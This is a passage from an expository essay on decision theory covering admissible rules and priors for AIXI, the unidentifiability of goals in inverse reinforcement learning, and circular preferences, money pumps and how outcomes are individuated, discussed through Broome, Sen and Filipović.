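Statisticians have a similar test, and theirs often does rule out some behaviour. A decision rule says what to do for each possible set of data, and its *risk* in a given state of the world is its expected loss there. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

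In the 1940s, Abraham Wald proved the first complete class theorems, which connect admissibility with priors. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) summarises the simplest case. If there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible rule is *Bayes*, meaning that it minimises expected loss under some prior. Conversely, a rule that is Bayes under a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible.

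The three-step agent shows how much this can exclude. Suppose its reward is the number of 1s it observes, and the only possible environments are the two from before, where L produces the 1s in the first and R produces them in the second. Trying L first and then adapting earns 3 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Always pressing L earns 3 in the first but 0 in the second, so the adaptive policy dominates it. Of the 128 deterministic policies, only the eight that do best under the even prior are admissible.

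Always pressing L is still Bayes-optimal if the agent is certain it is in the first environment, because rewards in the second then don't affect its expected reward. Allowing priors that assign probability 1 to one environment raises the number of permitted policies to 32. The other 96 are not optimal under any prior over the two environments. Under one of them, the agent starts with L, sees a 1, and switches to R anyway.

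| Priors the observer may use | Policies optimal under some such prior | Policies excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Positive probability on both environments, and on no others | 8 | 120 |
| Any prior over the two environments | 32 | 96 |
| Any universal prior | 128 | 0 |

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the geometric idea behind Wald's result. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its reward in one environment on the horizontal axis and its reward in the other on the vertical axis. Choosing at random between policies fills the space between their points. Admissible policies lie on the upper right edge, and through each point of that edge we can draw a straight line with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives the prior. The edge here runs from (3, 2) to (2, 3), and its slope corresponds to equal probabilities.

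The goal is fixed and the prior is free both here and in Leike and Hutter's theorem, but the lists of possible environments differ. If the list has only two environments, a foolish policy may do well in neither. Leike and Hutter's list includes all the computable environments, so every policy has "buddy" environments in which it does well.

The same thing can happen in applied statistics. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policymaker who must decide from data whether to adopt a treatment. One option is a threshold rule, such as "treat if the estimate is above 2". Karlin and Rubin proved that in the standard problem every other kind of rule is dominated by some threshold rule, so "treat if the estimate is between 2 and 3, but not if it is higher" is inadmissible. But if even unlimited data would leave the treatment's effect uncertain,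 every rule is admissible, including this one.

With infinitely many states, an admissible rule also need not be a Bayes rule. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a general version of Wald's theorem: under certain continuity and compactness conditions, every admissible rule is either Bayes or a limit of Bayes rules. Duanmu and Roy's example of a limit is the sample mean as an estimate of the centre of a normal distribution. It is admissible but isn't Bayes under any ordinary prior, although the Bayes rules for wider and wider priors approach it.

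For forecasters, the result can be the reverse of Leike and Hutter's. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) finds that usually no predictor is admissible when judged by long-run average loss. If a predictor does badly on data from some source, averaging its probabilities equally with the true probabilities for that source gives a new predictor that, in the long run, does perfectly on that source and no worse on any other. With logarithmic loss, the averaging adds at most one bit to the total loss, which is negligible over many rounds. An agent can't hedge this safely, because pressing R once may lose it every later reward.

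### Would a natural prior help?

If everyone agreed on one universal machine, AIXI would be a specific agent, apart from ties, and calling something AIXI would exclude nearly all behaviour. But it is hard to find a good reason to prefer one machine. Leike and Hutter think the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but they have no definition that excludes them. One proposal is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only four extra bits when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The translation in the other direction is also short if the dogma is simple, like "always press L". So the test mainly excludes complicated dogmas, and someone still has to choose the reference machine.

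The choice of machine matters less for prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) contrasts "natural" machines, for which the simplest continuation of a long run of zeros is another zero, with "gruesome" ones, for which it is a switch to ones. The standard reply is that the resulting priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Neth objects that computable approximations to these priors don't always converge, so the reply works only for predictors that nobody could build.

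The convergence reply fails for an agent that acts, even with unlimited computing power. As long as the agent obeys, the dogmatic prior and the ordinary one agree on every observation. They disagree about what would happen if it disobeyed, and the dogmatic agent never finds out because it never disobeys. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI need not converge to acting optimally.

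*From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless defends the prior as "not an arbitrary choice", on the grounds that algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That is a reason to favour simple environments, but not to measure simplicity in any particular language. The paper also grants that AIXI is optimal only on average under this prior, so Leike and Hutter's point still holds.

One could also average over all universal machines instead of choosing one, but someone would still have to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that, for sequence prediction, the priors produced by these weighted averages are exactly the priors of single universal machines, so averaging does not narrow the choice of prior. Young sees this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines, because it shows that a class of machines with special advantages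 could not allow arbitrary weights.

Another response is to change the agent to one that uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment its prior covers, whatever positive weights the prior gives them. But this agent no longer maximises expected reward under its beliefs, and it will eventually try actions that may be traps. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it rules out no behaviour over any finite number of rounds.

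## A person whose goals and errors cannot be told apart

Dewey's construction fits a goal to an agent's behaviour, and Leike and Hutter's fits beliefs to it. Both assume that the agent pursues its goal perfectly. People don't, so an observer who wants to infer a person's goal must also decide which of their actions were mistakes. The observer has so much freedom in deciding this that opposite goals fit the person's behaviour equally well, even if the observer knows all of it.

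### Rewards that explain a policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A psychologist might use it to find out what a mouse wants, or an engineer to teach a car to drive from recordings of good drivers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) begin with an observer who knows an agent's whole policy and knows that it is optimal.

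Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a Markov reward, here a number $R(s)$ for each state $s$, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same matrix for an agent following the policy $\pi$. The total discounted reward from each starting state is then $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action ever leads to a better future, so that $P_\pi V\ge P_aV$ in every state. Written out in full, the condition is

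$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Setting $R=0$ satisfies this for every policy, as constant utility did for histories.

Suppose a robot has two rooms, A and B, and at each step can stay where it is or switch. If it goes to room B and stays there, the condition reduces to $R(B)\ge R(A)$. This excludes any reward function that favours room A, but still allows a reward of zero in both rooms. If the robot switches rooms at every step, the condition requires $R(A)=R(B)$, so only a constant reward explains its behaviour. If rewards can also depend on actions, a reward of 1 for each switch explains it too.

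Ng and Russell suggest avoiding the zero reward by choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than its rivals by as much as possible. The answer then depends on the observer's choice of rule, because many other reward functions would also fit the behaviour.

### A lost game of chess

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that behaviour is optimal. They describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between $-1$ and 1 to each combination of state and action. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a deterministic policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

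Suppose a chess player can checkmate at once, repeat the position for a draw, or retreat a bishop that is under attack. Retreating lets the opponent checkmate on the next move. The player retreats the bishop and loses. At least five pairs explain this:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | Next time, with checkmate available and nothing under attack |
|---|---|---|
| To lose | Finds the best move for that goal | Avoids checkmate |
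| To win | Finds the worst move for that goal | Avoids checkmate |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of moves | Does whatever the list says |
| To win | Saves attacked pieces, otherwise finds the best move | Checkmates |
| To lose | Saves attacked pieces, otherwise finds the worst move for that goal | Checkmates |

More games would help to some extent. If the player checkmates next time, they are neither a perfect maximiser of losses nor a perfect minimiser of wins. But no number of games can separate the last two rows, which agree in every position. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

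$$(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

An observer can also keep the assumption that the person maximises perfectly by changing the reward. Let $R_\pi$ be 1 for the move that $\pi$ makes in each position and 0 for any other, which is the indicator utility applied one step at a time. A greedy planner, which always takes the largest immediate reward, then plays as $\pi$ does. A planner that takes the smallest immediate reward plays the same moves when given $-R_\pi$, and so does an indifferent planner that plays $\pi$ whatever the reward. The indifferent planner is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

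A planner specifies what the person would do if they wanted something else, which nobody can observe while the person's wants stay the same. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so the observer can predict every move. But to help, the observer also needs to know what the person wants. For example, a chess coach should point out a checkmate to a player who wants to win, but keep quiet if the player wants to lose.

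Suppose the coach takes over the board instead, and a win is worth either 1 or $-1$ to the player, with the opposite value for a loss. Forcing a draw falls short of the best result by 1 in either case, which is half the largest possible shortfall of 2. No policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall, because the shortfalls under $R$ and $-R$ always add up to the gap between the best and worst results, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews, one reviewer found little novelty in the bound and thought the result about simplicity was the main contribution.

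### Preferring simple explanations

The greedy planner, with a reward built to fit the person's behaviour, looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as AIXI's prior does for environments. They show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the degenerate ones.

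A program that produces the simplest pair $(p,R)$ compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ can also run $p$ on $R$ to get $\pi$, given some extra instructions. A few more instructions turn $\pi$ into an indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero, or turn $\pi$ into $R_\pi$ and attach the greedy planner. If the language can express these steps in at most $c$ extra bits, each of these degenerate pairs is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair. By the same reasoning, $(-p,-R)$ is within $c$ bits of $(p,R)$ for every compatible pair $(p,R)$.

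The proof assumes that $c$ is small, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "reasonable" if it meets this condition. The assumption seems mild, because ordinary programming languages can express "return this policy whatever the input" or "reverse the sign" very briefly. But as with AIXI's prior, someone could choose a perverse language, such as one in which only the sensible pair has a short program.

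Even with a reasonable language, the theorem only limits how much a preference for simplicity can count against degenerate pairs. The sensible pair could still be the simplest of all. If $c$ is 20 bits, a degenerate pair may have only about a millionth of the simplest pair's prior probability, and further observations wouldn't change that ratio, because the pairs make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair of goals and errors is more complex than the degenerate pairs, which treat either none of a person's actions as mistakes or all of them. One of their examples is an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must specify how much of each offer was error, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain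 none of this information. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after an argument, which suggests that no short formula extracts the mistakes from the behaviour.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest description of the behaviour. For a chess program that searches two moves ahead and overvalues bishops, the shortest description of its moves may well be its source code, which already contains a goal and a faulty planner. The sensible pair would then be barely more complicated than that description. It is unknown whether the shortest description of human behaviour contains a goal and a faulty planner in the same way. The NeurIPS reviewer also called the corresponding assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, but found the later explanation convincing.

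The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its negative is about as simple, since "choose the highest" is no shorter than "choose the lowest". Always taking the shortest program might still favour one of them, but the conclusion about whether the player wants to win would then depend on a few bits' difference in how the two are written in the chosen language.

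Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to run $\pi$ once for every available move, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs it only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both the indifferent and greedy pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer could use one of these pairs in half of all situations and the other in the rest, and reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward doesn't change how their complexities compare.

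### Assumptions about error

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. The most common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often:

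$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes both the indifferent planner and the planner that prefers bad moves. Without that requirement the old ambiguity returns, because reversing the signs of $\beta$ and of all the values leaves every probability the same.

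If the observer also knows the environment's dynamics and the discount factor, behaviour reveals a good deal about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result, which determines the reward up to a "potential". This is a number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state, which can change the reward to

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent gains the potential on entering a state and gives it back on leaving, so the total changes only by an amount fixed at the start. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards for events that never happen.

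Noise is a poor model of systematic mistakes. Suppose our player saves the bishop nine times out of ten when he could checkmate instead. With $\beta=1$, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that saving the bishop is worth $\ln 9\approx2.2$ more to the player than winning at once. If the player overlooks checkmates when a piece is under attack, more games will make the observer more confident of this wrong conclusion.

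*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried adding particular biases by hand. They have also tried learning the planner from data, but this requires a further assumption to separate the planner from the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which rewards remain possible under several popular models, and which errors in those models can be tolerated. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate both the ambiguity about rewards and the errors in the models, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

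A person may also make mistakes because they are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that what an observer can infer depends on how the person is assumed to learn. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall per round shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best action by guessing whatever the learner did last. But the observer can't recover the full reward function, because someone who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

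If the learner instead approaches noisy rationality quickly enough, an observer can infer the differences between its rewards from how often it chooses each option. With $\beta=1$, choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10% implies that thrillers are worth $\ln2\approx0.7$ more than comedies, and comedies $\ln3\approx1.1$ more than westerns. The observer must know $\beta$ to calculate these differences, and must fix the total of the rewards to set their zero point.

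### Changing the environment

Watching the same agent in several environments can reveal much more than watching it in one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent might also value a square y that lies on some of those routes. An experimenter who moves the walls can find out whether it does, and can measure how much further the agent will walk for x than for y.

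If experimenters can choose any dynamics, they can recover the reward function to any accuracy, up to the choice of zero and unit. They can never rule out a constant reward, however. They first find the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, which halves the number of candidates each time. For every other state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Rome got its utility of 0.7 in the same way under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The experimenters can test all the states at once, so they need only about twenty environments for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

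This method works because Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal in every environment and wants the same things in all of them. It does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, because we can treat the arrangement of the walls as part of the state, so that one policy covers every maze, and then construct the same pairs for that policy.

An observer who compares environments also needs assumptions about what the agent believes. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, even when the behaviour doesn't fully identify it. Economists often assume "rational expectations" in such work, meaning that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, so an observer can't explain an odd choice by a mistaken belief about them.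 *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect a traveller's beliefs or constraints if the model leaves them out. For example, a commuter who never takes the train may dislike trains or may not know that there is one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows for one kind of apparent error. Its agent needs effort to gather information (the attention cost), so it may choose badly because looking more carefully wasn't worth it. From behaviour in two or more environments, an observer can work out which combinations of utility and attention cost are possible, but generally can't narrow them down to one. This requires assuming that the agent balances the two optimally and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

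Biases in what people notice create a further ambiguity, even when we know what they want. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal on 50% of visits and another on 20%, and a customer remembers half of all bad meals as good. To this customer, the restaurants seem to serve good meals 75% and 60% of the time. Now suppose an unbiased customer chooses between restaurants that really do serve good meals at those rates. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both customers start with the same beliefs and use Thompson sampling, their choices have exactly the same probabilities. An observer who sees only their choices therefore cannot tell the two customers apart.

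Biechy and colleagues show that an experimenter can sometimes detect confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person eventually abandons the option, while a biased person who is already confident enough may explain away the failures and keep choosing it. The test requires the experimenter to know the person's starting beliefs and learning rule. It can't detect bias in a person who overlooks a fixed share of successes but notices every failure, because that person reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased one would. It also doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would react to every possible intervention.

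### What people say, and how they decide

Asking the player whether they wanted to win does not by itself reveal their goal, because the answer is also an action, and an indifferent planner can produce "I wanted to win" just as it can produce a bishop move. To use the answer as evidence about goals, the observer has to assume something about when people tell the truth and how well they know what they want.

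In practice, a few such assumptions may resolve much of the ambiguity. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which people label some examples for a learning algorithm, such as "this is a case of anchoring, and anchoring is a bias". The algorithm can then use psychology papers and other writing as information about preferences and biases, not just as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong notes that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and that a more intelligent algorithm wouldn't help if the categories are unclear.

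In a comment on Armstrong's article, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may eat a cake and later disapprove of having eaten it. If their preferences stayed the same in between, a bias must explain the difference. Martin expects that people would still have to label some biases, but perhaps fewer. The comparison assumes stable preferences, and it can't reveal a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

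Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confident manner, that he has a better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or low. That would show which explanation is right only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Human brains have no labelled variables, so an observer who looks inside one must also work out what its states represent.

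## A chooser with circular preferences

In each construction so far, the observer could choose the goal, the beliefs or the planner after seeing the behaviour. An observer who must assign utilities to a short list of outcomes, fixed in advance, has much less freedom. Suppose a deterministic agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. By Dewey's proof, it maximises some utility function over histories. But a utility function on A, B and C alone can account for these choices only if it gives all three the same utility.

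Without ties, the choices would require

$$U(A)>U(B)>U(C)>U(A),$$

but $U(A)$ can't be greater than itself. If we allow ties, each $>$ becomes $\ge$, and the three utilities must be equal. Every possible choice is then optimal, as with any constant utility function.

The difficulty disappears if utility can also depend on the menu. Let picking A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {C, A} each have a utility of 1, and the other three combinations of option and menu a utility of 0. The agent's choice on each menu is then the only optimal one. If we treat the menu as an observation and the choice as an action, this is the indicator utility for an agent that acts once.

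This redescription works because each outcome now appears on only one menu. Transitivity connects two choices only if they share an outcome, as the choice between A and B and the choice between B and C share B. Once "B when A was available" and "B when C was available" are different outcomes, the choices share no outcome, so any combination of them fits some ranking.

### What a fixed list of outcomes excludes

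Three options form three pairs, so there are $2^3=8$ possible patterns of choice. A utility function without ties ranks the options, and there are $3!=6$ rankings, each of which produces a different pattern. The two patterns left over are the circle above and its reverse. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns but only 120 rankings, so no utility function without ties can produce the other 904 patterns.

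| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

With ten options, a pattern picked at random has about a 1 in 9.7 million chance of fitting a ranking. If utility can also depend on the menu, every pattern in the table fits some utility function.

The hypothesis of a fixed ranking can therefore make predictions. An observer who has seen the agent choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E can predict its other six choices among the five options. If utility can depend on the menu, those four choices imply nothing about the other six. (Economists use the same idea to test shoppers' purchases.)

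### The money pump

The usual argument against circular preferences is that they can cost money. Suppose the agent holds A and would pay a penny to act on any of its preferences. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. It loses another three pennies each time the trader repeats the cycle.

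If utility depends only on what the agent has at the end, and more money is always better, this behaviour can't be optimal. Refusing every offer would have left the agent with A and three more pennies.

But a utility function over histories can make the losses worthwhile. Let each swap in the agent's preferred direction add 2 to its utility, and each penny spent subtract 1. One circuit is then worth $6-3=3$, while refusing every offer is worth 0. After a hundred circuits, the agent has lost 300 pennies but gained a net 300 units of utility, and it would still choose to continue. Similarly, people who pay to ride a merry-go-round end up where they started with less money, and we don't conclude that their preferences are flawed.

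The money pump therefore shows that something is wrong only if we already know that the agent places no value on the swaps themselves. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, similarly argues that we can't use money pumps to decide how finely to describe outcomes, because in using them we already assume that outcomes should be described as exchangeable goods. Arguments from coherence to AI risk also need a similar premise.

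The simple pump also works only on an agent that doesn't plan ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as it refuses one. The agent can foresee that if it holds B, it will pay to get A. So when it holds C, accepting B would mean ending up with A, and it prefers C to A. It therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with C and a penny less, which it prefers to where it started. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that plan ahead, but those also work only if the agent doesn't value the trades themselves.

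### When two outcomes count as the same

Some people choose in circles for good reasons. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) gives an example, retold in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), of a guest who chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, takes the small one out of politeness. These choices match the circular chooser's, with the big apple as A, the orange as B and the small apple as C.

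The circle disappears if manners are part of the outcome. The guest then prefers the big apple taken politely to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big apple taken rudely.

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. Again, we can split staying at home into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one.

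Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who only wants a high return. Herb picks Fiat over Renault and Renault over Volkswagen, but he picks Volkswagen over Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. If we split "Fiat" into buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available and buying Fiat when it isn't, just as we split "home", Herb's preferences become transitive too. Broome asked "Where will it all end?", because splitting options this way can make any pattern of preferences transitive.

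### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that two outcomes count as distinct exactly when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. Maurice can distinguish between the two ways of staying at home if one of them really is cowardly, since cowardice makes an outcome worse. But Herb can't distinguish between Fiat alongside Renault and Fiat alongside Volkswagen, because the return is the same. Broome regarded this rule as essentially the same as allowing every distinction but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that don't matter.

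The rule does bring a substantive theory of value into a formal theory, as Broome intended. We can check whether preferences are transitive without knowing what they are about, but to check whether a difference justifies a preference, we need a view about what is worth caring about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that the position of the "moderate Humean" is unstable. The moderate Humean agrees with David Hume that no preference is irrational on its own, but adds that some combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, every pattern of choices is acceptable, and that any limit on how they may do so makes some preferences irrational on their own, such as Herb's preference for Fiat alongside Renault over Fiat alongside Volkswagen.

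The rule is often hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Filipović imagines that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but expects to watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see real ones. If feeling silly makes staying at home worse, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat alongside Volkswagen doesn't count too. If feeling silly doesn't make it worse, Maurice may wonder why rationality requires him to ignore something he minds.

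### A sandwich for a change

A different case is someone who chose peanut butter over jam yesterday and wants jam today for that reason. Letting utility depend on the menu was enough for the circular chooser, but it doesn't help here because the menu is the same on both days. A utility function over histories can represent this person by adding 1 for each sandwich that differs from the one before.

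To compare these three kinds of utility function, suppose an observer shows an agent each of the menus {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A} twice. The agent makes six choices, so there are $2^6=64$ possible records. If ties don't count, the numbers that fit are:

| What utility may depend on | Records that fit | Records excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The option | 6 | 58 |
| The option and the menu | 8 | 56 |
| The whole history | 64 | 0 |

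A utility function that depends on the menu still requires the agent to make the same choice whenever the same menu comes up. The sandwich eater doesn't do even this, and few people would call them irrational.

Broome's rule can allow the distinction between jam after peanut butter and jam after jam, because variety makes lunch more enjoyable and enjoyment is a reason to prefer something. But suppose the person got no extra enjoyment from variety and just wanted today's sandwich to differ from yesterday's. They would make the same choices, but the rule would allow the distinction only if variety had value apart from enjoyment.

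### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, wanted to keep decision theory at the centre of a Humean account of rationality, but recognised that fine distinctions between outcomes threaten to empty the axioms of content. If "home when the alternative was Rome" is a separate outcome, nobody can offer Maurice a choice between it and mountaineering, because the alternative would then be mountaineering, not Rome. No set of actual choices could therefore show that his preferences were circular.

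Dreier's solution is to apply the axioms to preferences about these impossible choices too. If Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must also prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can't face that choice, but he can imagine it and report what he would prefer. If he would still prefer mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive. Transitivity then rules out some states of mind, though still no behaviour.

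Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she would fail the test designed for him, since she prefers skiing to staying at home in any case. This seems to show only that the test should use the distinction each person actually draws. For Mauricette, the test would be whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home.

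Herb is a harder case for the test because, as Filipović points out, he may well prefer Fiat alongside Renault to Volkswagen, even as an imaginary choice, and so pass. The test catches people who have never considered why they choose as they do, but it misses people whose preferences are consistently peculiar.

The sandwich eater's preferences are easier to investigate. We can't change what someone ate yesterday, but on Monday we can ask them to choose lunches for both Monday and Tuesday. There are four two-day plans, which form six pairs and allow 64 patterns of choice. Only 24 of these patterns fit a ranking of the plans, so even a utility function on whole histories rules out 40 patterns if we can offer the histories in different pairs. It rules out no patterns only if the observer sees a single history, or if each plan counts as a new outcome whenever it is paired with a different alternative.

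### Objectives, norms and information

Sen draws the more general conclusion from cases like these that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The sandwich eater's choices of peanut butter yesterday and jam today are consistent if the person wants variety, but what the person ate doesn't show whether they wanted variety, changed their mind or made a mistake. Even the count of 904 excluded patterns relies on an assumption from outside the choices, that each option is the same thing on every menu.

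Some menus affect choices because they carry information. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Ordinary expected utility can explain this. Suppose tea is worth 10 if the host doesn't use cocaine and 0 if the host does, and staying at home is worth 6. A guest who is 80% sure that the host doesn't use it expects 8 from tea and accepts. The offer of cocaine removes the doubt, so tea is worth 0 and the guest stays at home. This explanation also predicts that a guest who learns of the host's habit from a neighbour will refuse an invitation that mentions only tea.

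In cases involving manners, Bossert and Suzumura keep the outcomes simple and put the norm in a separate list of forbidden choices. The dessert guest may not take the bigger of two apples, so taking the small one doesn't show which the guest prefers, and the ranking "big apple, orange, small apple" fits all three choices. If we fix this norm in advance, the theory still rules out many patterns of choice. With five desserts, including these two apples, the norm dictates one of the ten pairwise choices, and the theory allows 96 of the 1,024 possible patterns.

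But Bossert and Suzumura's framework puts almost no restriction on the norms. An observer who could write the norms after seeing the choices could forbid every option the agent didn't take, and any behaviour would then fit. Bossert and Suzumura claim only that their method can incorporate whatever norms there are, not that arbitrary norms are desirable. Norms of this kind also can't explain the sandwich eater unless the description of today's menu includes yesterday's lunch.

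### Does the theory need a view about value?

Mamou thinks that Broome wants decision theory to settle whether a choice is described well, which should be left to a separate theory. Decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent, and only then tests the agent's preferences. Cowardice matters to Maurice and yesterday's lunch matters to the sandwich eater, so both belong in the description.

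This prevents people from rewriting the description afterwards to excuse a mistake. But Filipović objects that it does not exclude Herb, who cares a lot about which shares he is comparing. If the separate theory accepts whatever people care about, hardly anyone will count as irrational. A theory that rejects some of those concerns requires the same kind of judgment about value as Broome's rule.

Filipović would instead stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity isn't a universal requirement of rationality. It might apply to an investor who cares only about returns, but not to someone like Maurice planning a holiday. The axiom would keep its strength where it applies, but we would still need to know where that is. Answering "wherever preferences shouldn't depend on the alternatives" raises nearly the same question as Broome's.

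Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can avoid most of this argument. They need to know whether Maurice minds being a coward, not whether he ought to mind. A psychologist could propose that Maurice distinguishes between ways of staying at home only by whether they are cowardly, and then look for circular preferences that cowardice can't explain. The proposal might be wrong, but it rules out some behaviour as long as the psychologist doesn't add new distinctions whenever it fails.

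### Recasting moral theories

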